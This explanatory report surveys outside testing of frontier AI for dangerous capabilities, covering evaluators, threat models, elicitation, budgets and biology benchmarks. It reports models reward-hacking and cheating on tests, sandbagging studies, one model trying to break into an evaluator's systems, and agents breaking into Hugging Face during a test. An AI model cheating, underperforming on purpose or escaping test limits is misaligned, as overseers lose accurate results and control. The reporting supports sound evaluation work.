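# Third-party tests of dangerous AI capabilities: what the evidence since ChatGPT has and has not shown

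## Who the outside evaluators are and what they test for

Third-party evaluators of AI models are organisations outside the companies that build them, including nonprofits, firms, university groups and government institutes. Some of them test leading models for the potential to cause severe harm, often before public release. They try to find out whether a model could help someone mount a biological or cyber attack, whether it could operate for long stretches without people, and whether it deceives those who run it. Hardly anyone did this when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* found that outside evaluators of all kinds published at least 449 reports on leading models, with 1,120 separate findings, between March 2023 and August 2026.

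Developers also test their own models, and with better access. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early blueprint from staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, argues that nothing can replace internal testing. A company's researchers know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders who use an API, the interface through which other people's software sends requests to a model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an essay from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that an independent evaluator can check a company's claims without a conflict of interest and can decide for itself which risks to examine. A government evaluator can also draw on national-security expertise. But the essay also says that the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

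Some outside evaluators are more independent of the developer than others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' own industry body, describes several jobs that a company may give them. They may check the company's work by rerunning its tests or reviewing their design. They may test the model using methods they choose themselves. Or they may provide expertise or access the company lacks, as virologists or people cleared to see classified material do. The strength of the evidence depends on the arrangement. A rerun can expose a coding error, but if the original test measured knowledge of textbook biology instead of the skills an attacker needs, the rerun will too. When a company brings in specialists to fill a gap, it has often already chosen the question they will work on.

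### Capabilities, threat models and thresholds

A *dangerous capability* is an ability of a model that could materially help cause severe harm, whoever or whatever uses it. One example is finding a flaw in software and writing code to exploit it. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine such abilities, including deception, manipulation, acquiring weapons, building other AI systems, and self-proliferation, in which a model escapes its computer, earns money and rents more machines to run on. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Many of these abilities also have honest uses. Security engineers find software flaws for a living, for example, so knowing that a model can do this isn't enough to judge how dangerous it is.

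That takes a *threat model*, which is a stated account of who would cause a harm, by what steps, and which step the AI would make easier. Suppose a criminal gang with little technical skill wants to shut down a water company's network and demand a ransom. The gang knows its target and has a way to collect the money, but it needs a model to find a way into the network. An evaluator who starts from this account will design the test differently from one who starts with a list of hard hacking puzzles. UK AISI suggests that if the feared attacker is a beginner, the test should use a beginner's prompts, perhaps copied from recorded conversations between real beginners and AI systems. A test that used an expert's well-aimed questions would not measure how much the model helps a beginner.

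AISI wrote that without rigorous risk modelling it "cannot translate evaluation results into actual assessments of risks". Detailed threat models often depend on sensitive information about attackers and their methods, and AISI also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Readers of a public report therefore often see a score without the full account needed to interpret it.

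A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger protections. One example, from a safety framework on the website of the nonprofit evaluator METR, is the ability to enable a non-expert to develop, acquire or deploy a chemical or biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the first three detailed company policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and found that each covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research.

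Because thresholds of this sort are written in words and tests produce numbers, somebody has to decide which score on which test means that a model has crossed a threshold. Under a company's policy, the company makes that decision, and an outside evaluator supplies evidence for it. AISI's stated goal is to attach a set of tests to each threshold and specify in advance which results would show that a model has crossed it, which would make a bad score harder to explain away afterwards.

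### The evaluators and their history

The first of the present outside evaluators began as a team led by Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because, as TIME reported, she felt that a neutral third party should be developing these tests. The team, called ARC Evals, was part of a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. On 17 March 2023 it published its account of testing whether OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude could gain resources and evade human oversight on its own. Barnes reported that neither could, though both managed some of the component tasks, and she called the testing "insufficient for many reasons".

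By December 2023 the team had become METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) named its subject "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning the ability to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and cope with new obstacles. Autonomy has remained METR's main concern, and METR has since added AI's contribution to AI research. METR's site lists 15 reports on model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, for which METR accepts no payment. Twelve were done in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could test without permission because anyone can download them.

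Apollo Research started in May 2023 with a narrower focus on deception, particularly *scheming*, in which a model covertly works against its developers or users in pursuit of an unintended goal. On 1 November 2023, it showed officials and company leaders at the UK's AI Safety Summit an experiment testing whether GPT-4, under pressure, would trade on inside information and lie about it. The field was small, and evaluators worked for one another. In its first-year review, Apollo Research (2024) reported a staff of 15, a contract to build deception tests for AISI, and a job testing OpenAI's fine-tuning service (which lets customers train a model further) before its release.

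AISI has tested models since November 2023. The British government founded it that year as the AI Safety Institute and changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. Its scope is the widest of any evaluator here. It tests models for help with chemical and biological misuse, cyberattack skills, autonomous operation and effects on society such as manipulation. It also tries to break the safeguards that companies build around their models. It has concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power used in training as a rough guide, and it concedes that this could miss other risky systems.

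AISI's essay also sets out how much testing a model should get. Automated tests come first and take a few days. If they turn up something worrying, specialists spend one to two weeks trying to get better performance out of the model and devising new attacks on its protections. If the model is much more capable than earlier ones, subject experts probe it for several more weeks, sometimes alongside trials with human volunteers. AISI described this as an ideal it was still working towards. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they now get days with a model before release, where they used to get weeks. By AISI's timings, that is enough for little more than the automated tests.

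The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to MeriTalk, it later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. An early report (US AISI, 2024) covers an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the institute tested for cyber skills, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards before the model's release in October 2024. In an interview with Lawfare, Christina Knight counted ten such institutes or similar offices worldwide and described them as government-backed scientific offices that need not have regulatory powers.

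Other organisations specialise:

- **Biology.** SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests models' practical knowledge of virology. RAND, the American policy research institute, has studied whether models help people plan biological attacks. Active Site runs trials in which novices attempt real laboratory work with and without AI.
- **Hacking and agent behaviour.** Palisade Research examines models' hacking skills and their conduct as agents, including whether they resist being shut down. Transluce builds tools for searching through large volumes of model behaviour for things nobody thought to test.

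Governments, meanwhile, pressed companies to say what they would do about test results. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed there to work on shared thresholds. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). That same month, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pooled two years of the institute's own tests on more than 30 systems. It was the broadest public record from a single evaluator up to that date, but it reports trends and does not compare named models or companies.

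In May 2026 CAISI extended its agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had done more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, which makes METR an *embedded evaluator*. Access still depends on the companies' consent, but *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reported that California and dozens of countries want to make audits mandatory.

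### What a model can do, whether its protections hold, and how it behaves

Evaluators test a model for three different things, and a result for one is easy to mistake for a result for another. The first is what the model *can do*. Refusals can hide this, so developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains. If such a version scores high on questions about viruses, that does not mean a member of the public could get the same help. The second is whether the *protections hold*, which evaluators test by leaving them on and trying to break them. The third is how the model *tends to behave*. Evaluators give it a task and some freedom, and watch whether it lies, cheats or exceeds its instructions without being told to.

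Not everyone divides the work this way. Shevlane and colleagues separated capability from alignment, meaning whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully, and counted resistance to malicious users as part of alignment. The Frontier Model Forum describes a company process in two stages, one for capabilities and one for protections. The division into three is useful in cases like *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance on a test, where it would be wrong to merge findings about ability with findings about tendency. AISI reported in December 2025 that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but that it had seen no evidence of them attempting it spontaneously.

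### From a test result to harm

For a capability to end in harm, four things have to happen: the model must be able to do the task, a person or an AI agent must be able to use that ability, protections must fail, and whatever else the harm requires in the real world must succeed. The table shows these steps for two threat models.

| What must happen | A novice attempts a biological attack | An AI agent acts against its operators | Tests that bear on it |
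|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task | It writes and corrects laboratory procedures | It breaks into other computers | Question sets, written protocols, hacking exercises, long software tasks |
| Someone or something uses the ability | The novice gets further than with the internet alone | The agent tries it without being told to | Uplift trials for people; behaviour tests for agents |
| Protections fail | The model helps despite refusals and filters | Isolation and monitoring do not stop it | Attempts to break safeguards and evade monitoring |
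| The remaining steps succeed | The attacker obtains materials, produces and releases an agent, and escapes detection | The agent keeps its access and nobody shuts it down | No direct test; threat models, simulated networks and past incidents give partial evidence |

Most published results concern the top row, because automated tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat. The bottom row is nearly empty because trying out large-scale harm would itself be dangerous, so evaluators use harmless stand-ins and ask experts whether they are close enough. The step in the bottom row still matters, because even well-funded terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail, as Shevlane and colleagues remarked.

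A model with a striking test score may raise the overall risk by a little or a lot. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the four steps has a one-in-ten chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. An attempt then succeeds once in 10,000 tries. If a model raises the chance of doing the task to nine in ten, success becomes nine times as likely, but the chance is still below one in 1,000. A model that capable may also be a good coach, though. If it also raises the chance of the novice using the ability to nine in ten, success becomes 81 times as likely as at the start, or about one in 120. A trial with human participants can distinguish these cases, but a capability score can't.

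Failure on a capability test is more informative than success, provided the evaluator has drawn out the model's best performance. A model that cannot do the task adds no risk at that point in the threat model, even if its safeguards are weak. Success only means that the evaluator has to go on to the next row.

Protections vary with how a company releases a model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can remove much of its safety training. In late 2025, AISI estimated that the best downloadable models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, tests of what the best closed models can do also predict what people will soon be able to run with few or no protections.

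An AI agent may be dangerous before it is released. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued in response to such risks that public release is no longer the barrier that matters. Some evaluators now want outside testing to begin while a model is still in training.

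## How a test score is produced and what can make it misleading

In an agent test, an evaluator gives a model a goal and some tools, then lets it act for many steps without help. The score depends on both the model and the evaluator's choices, some of which can affect it as much as a year of progress in the models. AISI has described its hacking tests in enough detail to follow one through.

### One test from start to finish

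The evaluator starts from a threat model. In 2026 AISI reported results from two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must complete a multi-step attack. In one, *The Last Ones*, the attacker already has a foothold in a small company's network and nobody is defending it. A success is therefore evidence about attacks on small, undefended networks, but not that the model could have broken in or got past a security team. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, advises outside evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run any tests, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards.

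Someone then has to write the tasks. AISI divided *The Last Ones* into 32 steps, so the score records how far a model got as well as whether it finished. AISI also has a suite of shorter tasks, in which the model must find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a system with a security weakness. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, an American funder whose grants had paid for tests that government evaluators used, said new tasks should be bottlenecks in a threat model (an account of how harm could come about), resemble professional work, and ideally take leading experts days. Passing an easy task is weak evidence of danger, so it wanted tasks hard enough that a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm.

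Interpreting a score also requires a human baseline. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the institute timed human experts on over a third of the short tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It can use those times to convert success rates into a time horizon. For example, it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The baseline is weakest for the longest tasks, because only six take eight hours or more and AISI has timed few people on them. The baseline also depends on who is tested. The human testers in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire would. Someone who already knew the system might need much less time.

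A model on its own only produces text, so the evaluator builds a harness, software that runs the model's commands, shows it the results and keeps track of what it has done. Improving the harness is a large part of elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. Evaluators also rewrite prompts, add tools, generate several answers and pick the best, or have copies of the model criticise one another. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) cites research in which such techniques helped as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power.

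Evaluators have to do this tuning on different tasks from the ones they use for the final score. Otherwise they may fit the harness to the quirks of particular tasks and get a score that is too high. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ranks this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests tuning on 70–80% of the tasks and keeping the rest unseen until the final test.

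The evaluator also sets a budget, usually in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. To measure the trend on short tasks, AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple harness, so that it can compare models released years apart. It allows up to 100 million tokens on its ranges.

A model may take a different route each time, so one run is not enough. AISI first reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed *The Last Ones* in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10. The difference could be due to chance, because two versions that each succeeded 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The later version also completed AISI's other range, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence of improvement.

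Grading is simple when the model must find a flag, a hidden string that software can check. For open-ended work, such as a laboratory procedure, evaluators often have another model mark the answer against a rubric. They then need to compare a sample of its marks with those of human graders.

Finally, people read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI analysed 6,390 of them and found refusals and faulty tool use that a success rate alone would have hidden. Many transcripts would fill dozens of pages, so evaluators increasingly use models to search them. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour such as cheating. Its staff used a search tool and confirmed by hand every case of successful cheating they reported from it.

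### Why a failure sets only a lower bound

A model that fails a test with one harness and one budget might succeed with another setup. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the harness around a leading model, changing its instructions, its command-line tool and the way it handled long tasks, but not the model itself. The success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The model also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens it had needed with the old harness.

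Token budget can matter just as much. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI cyber range evaluation in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget tested. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), no model completed *The Last Ones* with less than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have accurately reported that every model failed.

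A token cap distorts results most on a test's hardest tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so agents are most likely to run out on the longest tasks. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon of the best models on AISI's short cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI had earlier estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, and at that rate a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months.

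Extra computing power raises scores on some tasks more than others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, with five runs per task for each model. They allowed far more tokens than usual and up to 999 submissions per run. Scores kept rising well past the usual token budgets on hard mathematics and command-line tasks, but AISI reported that every model levelled off within its usual budget on a set of medical questions. AISI's explanation is that extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

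In the cyber runs, the evaluators told the model whether it had succeeded. A real hacker often gets the same feedback, because a stolen password either opens the account or doesn't. But a novice following a written laboratory procedure may learn only weeks later that it was wrong. Large gains from extra tokens on hacking tasks are therefore weak evidence of similar gains in biology.

Not every test needs the largest possible budget. METR (2026) argues that a raw score is good enough where extra spending barely changes it, and that elsewhere the measure has to take spending into account. The right budget also depends on the threat model, since a petty criminal can't spend as much as an intelligence service. A low, fixed cap is reasonable for comparing models, but the resulting score is misleading if a reader takes it for the most that a model can do. OpenAI's playbook recommends that evaluators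 describe a score that is still rising as the budget grows as a lower bound.

### What a handful of runs can miss

Even with a good harness and a generous budget, chance can hide an ability. Suppose a model fails a task in all 10 runs. Its true success rate might be zero, but it need not be. If *p* is the true rate and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^10. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

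1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten straight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%. To lower that limit to 1%, the evaluator would need about 300 straight failures. Even then, the limit would apply only to the harness and budget used in the test.

A low success rate can still matter to an attacker. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is

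1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

or 64%. An evaluator who ran this model 10 times would see no successes at all about 82% of the time. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, a 2% success rate works out at about $500 per success. That is trivial for a gang that expects a large ransom.

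Irregular's proposed measure, *cost per success*, captures this better than an average score does. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI and Irregular found that it falls as the budget per run grows, because more runs succeed, then rises as models use tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget that gives the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for an evaluator if the attacker in the threat model is trying to save money.

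The calculation assumes that an attacker can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked. Both assumptions are realistic for someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program at home. But on a live network, the first few failures may alert the defenders, and in a laboratory each attempt uses time and materials. An average score can also hide which tasks the model solved. A 2% score on a test of 50 tasks could mean that the model solves every task once in 50 tries, or that it always solves one task and never the others. Retrying helps the attacker only in the first case, so evaluators need to publish results for each task.

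### What pushes a score down or up

OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, lists five problems that can make a test score misleading: refusals, sandbagging, contamination, reward hacking and broken tasks. OpenAI has a stake in how outsiders judge its models, and it wants evaluators to try its own Codex harness at a minimum. But the governments' guide warns of most of the same problems, and the stronger elicitation OpenAI calls for would tend to make its models look more dangerous.

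Refusals lower a model's score because the grading software records them as failures. Evaluators who can't get a version of the model with reduced safeguards can at least count the refusals and report them separately. Scores can also be too low because companies that host downloadable models sometimes compress or misconfigure them, so an evaluator may be testing a weaker model than the one the developer released.

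Sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms, also lowers a score, and it is harder to spot because a deliberate mistake can look just like an accidental one. Evaluators can test for it by giving a model a reason to fail and checking whether its answers get worse. In Apollo's test of this kind, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept answering correctly.

A model scores higher if it has seen the tasks or their answers in training, or finds them during the test. This is called contamination. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe models that searched the internet for walkthroughs of hacking puzzles while CAISI was testing them. Testers can reduce contamination by keeping tasks private and by cutting off internet access when a task doesn't require it.

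Reward hacking also raises scores. In one CAISI test, models were supposed to exploit a known flaw in a server, but some flooded the server until it crashed, and the grading software counted this as a success. Crashing a server is harmful, but it takes much less skill than the test was meant to measure. Models succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of the transcripts from that test, compared with 0.3% or less in two public sets of coding and hacking tasks. Even a small number of cheats can change a result substantially. METR cut its estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon from about 13 hours to 6 after excluding successes that came from reward hacking.

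Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reported that every model it had checked for cheating tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its figures. Asking the models about their cheating can't replace this review, because they described it as wrong less than half the time and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

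Broken tasks can make a score too low or too high. Every model fails if a necessary file is missing, while a weak model may pass if somebody has left the answer in a folder. AISI once set a cyber task that was impossible because of a configuration error. One model kept trying workarounds, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt failed, but AISI said it could have worked against a less secure setup. The model would then have been scored as passing a task that could not be solved as intended.

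These errors can make a score too high or too low, so evaluators have to check failures as well as successes. If they check only the surprising successes, they will catch cheating but miss refusals counted as failures, and the corrected score will be too low.

### What a report has to state

Before a reader can interpret a result, the evaluator has to state:

- the threat model, and whether the test was meant to find a model's limits, compare it with others or try its protections
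- what the tasks cover, and how many people of what skill provided the human baseline
- the version of the model, and which safeguards were active
- the harness and tools, and how much work went into elicitation
- the budget per run, and whether the score was still rising at the end
- the number of runs per task, the margin of error and, where attempts are repeatable, the cost per success
- how the evaluator looked for each hazard, and how many results changed as a consequence
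- who did the testing, what access they had and who paid them

Published reports have often left out how much time and computing power were available for a test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators from 2023 to 2025, giving each subject from 0 points for no disclosure to 2 for full disclosure. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests. The average was 1.25 for what had been evaluated, 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid, and 0.35 for access and resources, a category that includes time and computing power. Without knowing those limits, a reader can't tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the evaluator stopped too soon.

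## Biology tests that compare models with experts on paper

Because nobody can safely test whether a model helps someone make a dangerous virus, evaluators test a biologist's desk work: answering technical questions, writing laboratory instructions, working out why an experiment failed, and designing DNA or proteins on a computer. They give the same tasks to qualified scientists, whose average score becomes the expert baseline. Leading models now beat most of these baselines. How much that matters depends on what the tasks contain and what an attacker would still have to do.

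### Question sets

The best-known question set is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio published in April 2025. It has 322 questions about practical work in virology laboratories. Many are about experiments that have gone wrong, and some include images. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) explains that the question writers wanted problems whose answers nobody could find online. Many of the questions draw on tacit knowledge, which scientists learn in the lab and rarely write down. According to SecureBio, the test concentrates on methods that could be misused but leaves out openly hazardous material.

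Virologists specialise, so SecureBio compared the models with experts answering questions from their own sub-areas. The experts, who could use the internet, averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

These scores are low partly because of the format. VCT offers a list of possible answers, and a reply counts only if it picks out all the correct ones. If a question has three correct answers and a virologist has an independent 60% chance of spotting each, the virologist gets the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.6³). A low score may therefore greatly understate what an expert or a model knows.

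Models have kept improving on VCT, though slowly, gaining ten points in 14 months. *Biological weapons development*, a page on the score tracker TakeOverBench, lists Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 48%. In April 2026 SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, higher than every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* lists that model at about 54%, which means it still failed nearly half the questions.

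Beating every expert is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because many experts answered only part of a test. SecureBio's World Class Bio test has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. One expert outscored GPT-5.5 on it after answering two questions. Comparing a model with the experts' average is less sensitive to such luck.

UK AISI has two private question sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on experimental design, laboratory technique and the output of scientific software. Experts averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Most had doctorates, but AISI also accepted equivalent professional experience, such as four years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that background may have done little laboratory work. Models first beat the experts' biology average in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best models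 scored up to 60% above it.

### What "60% better than experts" means

That 60% is relative to the experts' score of 38%, so a model 60% better than the experts scores about 61% (0.38 × 1.6), or 23 percentage points more. AISI also reported that the best models were almost 90% better than experts at troubleshooting. The experts scored 44%, so the models scored about 83%.

| Test | Experts | Model | Model's relative lead | Model's errors |
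|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (o3) | 22.1% | 43.8% | 98% | 56% |
| AISI biology questions (best model, 2025) | 38% | about 61% | up to 60% | about 39% |
| AISI biology troubleshooting (best model, 2025) | 44% | about 83% | almost 90% | about 17% |

On VCT, o3 had the largest relative lead in the table and the lowest score. A relative lead depends heavily on how hard the test is for people. A perfect score would beat AISI's chemistry experts by only 108%, but would beat the experts on VCT by about 350%.

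A model's lead over experts helps judge whether it could stand in for an expert adviser. A novice who relies on the model also needs to know how often it is wrong, because they can't easily tell a bad answer from a good one.

### Writing and repairing laboratory procedures

In UK AISI's protocol tasks, a model writes a protocol, or step-by-step instructions, for an experimental procedure that has both legitimate and harmful uses. Other models score the protocol out of 10 against a rubric, and a score below five means that it lacks something essential. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of them worked.

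The laboratory check matters because automatic marking is hard to get right. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tested a similar grader at RAND and concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study. One unsolved problem was how a rubric should handle the order of the steps. A correct protocol can also be too hard for a beginner to follow, so AISI has run separate trials with novices.

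AISI's troubleshooting questions describe common laboratory problems. A model first outscored experts on them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model AISI tested did.

A harder version adds photographs. The questions are written as if a novice were asking for help, for example with contamination or an instrument reading. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three such tasks, and models did not outscore the experts until mid-2025. The test is still easier than the real task because the evaluator supplies a relevant photograph, while a real novice has to notice that something is wrong and work out what to photograph.

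### Design work on a computer

In AISI's 2025 tests, agents did worse when they had to combine several steps. One task was to design a plasmid, a small circle of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. The agent had to identify the right sequences, retrieve them from online databases, put them together and save the result in the correct format. Models could find the sequences from a general description but struggled to complete the design, and some failed to put the pieces in the right order.

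Newer models do well on some narrower design tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on designing DNA fragments that fit together, programming a laboratory robot, and getting a design past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The human experts had at least a year of relevant laboratory experience and two years of programming in Python. They spent 175 hours on the tasks and averaged 0.33 out of 1 on fragment design, 0.20 on programming the robot and 0.22 on evading the checks. On each task, every model that gave answers beat the median expert. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on fragment design, and two other models had perfect scores on the robot task.

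Part of that lead comes from programming. All three tasks required code, and SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the experts fell furthest behind in coding. The experts also had at most five hours per task and a flat fee of $200, while a determined attacker might spend months. They were most competitive at evading the suppliers' checks, for which there is no published method to copy. SecureBio suggests that this task may be the more relevant comparison for biosecurity.

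This task also has the most missing data. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time. OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without trained refusals, and that version got past one commercial screening program on most attempts. SecureBio describes the method as already known and inconvenient in practice.

Liu and colleagues ran the robot task in a real laboratory, with OpenAI's o4-mini-high writing the code. A human assistant told the model where the materials were, sent it photographs of the robot and passed on error messages. All three attempts produced the intended DNA. The model did better than in simulation, where it had not always checked its own work, so the simulation had understated its ability. But the model had a commercial kit, a working robot and a cooperative assistant.

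Mueller and Donoughe (2026) reported in *2025 in Review* that, at the end of 2025, agents could use protein-design software but still struggled with longer design projects because they applied their knowledge inconsistently across the many steps. When SecureBio later gave the same kind of project to GPT-5.5, refusals made the result hard to interpret. The model began every attempt at the planning task with a refusal, then often offered an "alternative" plan that met many of the original requirements. Discarding every answer that contains a refusal would therefore miss some of the help the model gave.

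### Rebuilding biological AI tools

Some developers of specialised biological AI tools keep their code private, partly to prevent misuse. That protection is weak if a general-purpose model can rebuild a tool from its published description. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and SecureBio, tested whether coding agents could do this. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor, the training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool, but no internet access. The evaluators compared the rebuilt tool with the original on one measure of performance.

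The agents succeeded on selected functions of the two simpler tools, a closed-source program for designing molecules and ProteinMPNN, which proposes protein sequences to fit a given structure. On the molecule designer, all four agents roughly matched the published share of chemically valid designs, even when they had only the abstract. On ProteinMPNN, with the full paper, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% of the original's score, and Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, averaged 92%. An attempt cost an average of about $13 for the molecule designer and $19 for ProteinMPNN, including computing.

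No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 99.6% on it when given the full paper, but it did so by building a lookup table of known structures instead of training a tool to generate new ones. Its average across the three tools is about 97% if the lookup scores count and about 63% if they are set to zero. The summary of SecureBio's earlier pre-release report gave only a single average for this model, 82%, so readers cannot tell from it whether the model had rebuilt each tool in the intended way.

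The failures are also hard to interpret. As a control, the evaluators ran RFdiffusion3's original training code for the same 12 hours, and it scored zero, so an agent might have succeeded with more time.

The successes also do not prove that an agent could rebuild a tool it had never encountered. ProteinMPNN's code has been public for years, and an automated search found possible signs of recalled details in 17 of 24 attempts to rebuild it. The search found few such signs for the closed-source molecule designer, but the agents' near-perfect scores on it come from an easy measure, whether the molecules were chemically valid, and a valid molecule may have no useful or harmful effect. The evaluators also supplied the training data, which someone trying to copy a restricted tool might not have. The result does show that withholding a tool's code is not enough to control access to everything the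 tool can do, and gives developers a reason to consider restricting sensitive data as well.

### What the scores leave out

Apart from a few laboratory checks, all these tests measure knowledge or work done on a computer. A person planning an attack would also need materials, equipment and manual skill. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that getting information is usually only an early step, and that an attack can still fail at every later one. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. They conclude that the AI models of the time posed no immediate biological risk, and call for evaluators to study all the steps instead of biological knowledge alone.

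That conclusion predates o3's VCT score and nearly all the design results, so it is a poor guide to what models know now. The argument about the later steps holds up better, because a higher score on a question set doesn't give anyone a laboratory. The biosecurity researcher Stephen Turner reviewed hundreds of papers, focusing on the gap between scores and real-world risk. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces that review. Mueller and Donoughe, who lead SecureBio and its AI team, also call it an open question how scores translate into real-world risk.

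Nevertheless, Peppin and colleagues themselves list specialist training and a deep understanding of laboratory protocols among the "formidable barriers" facing an attacker. VCT and AISI's troubleshooting questions test part of that understanding. A novice whose experiment failed used to need an expert to explain why. At least on these tests, a model's explanation is now more likely to be right than an expert's. This weakens one reason for thinking that novices would fail, but the tests don't measure whether novices could get the materials or do the work by hand.

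Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate even those remaining obstacles. They point out that not all tacit knowledge is manual skill and that many people already have access to laboratories. But they also think that a high score on these tests, unlike a low one, does little to settle whether a model would help an amateur.

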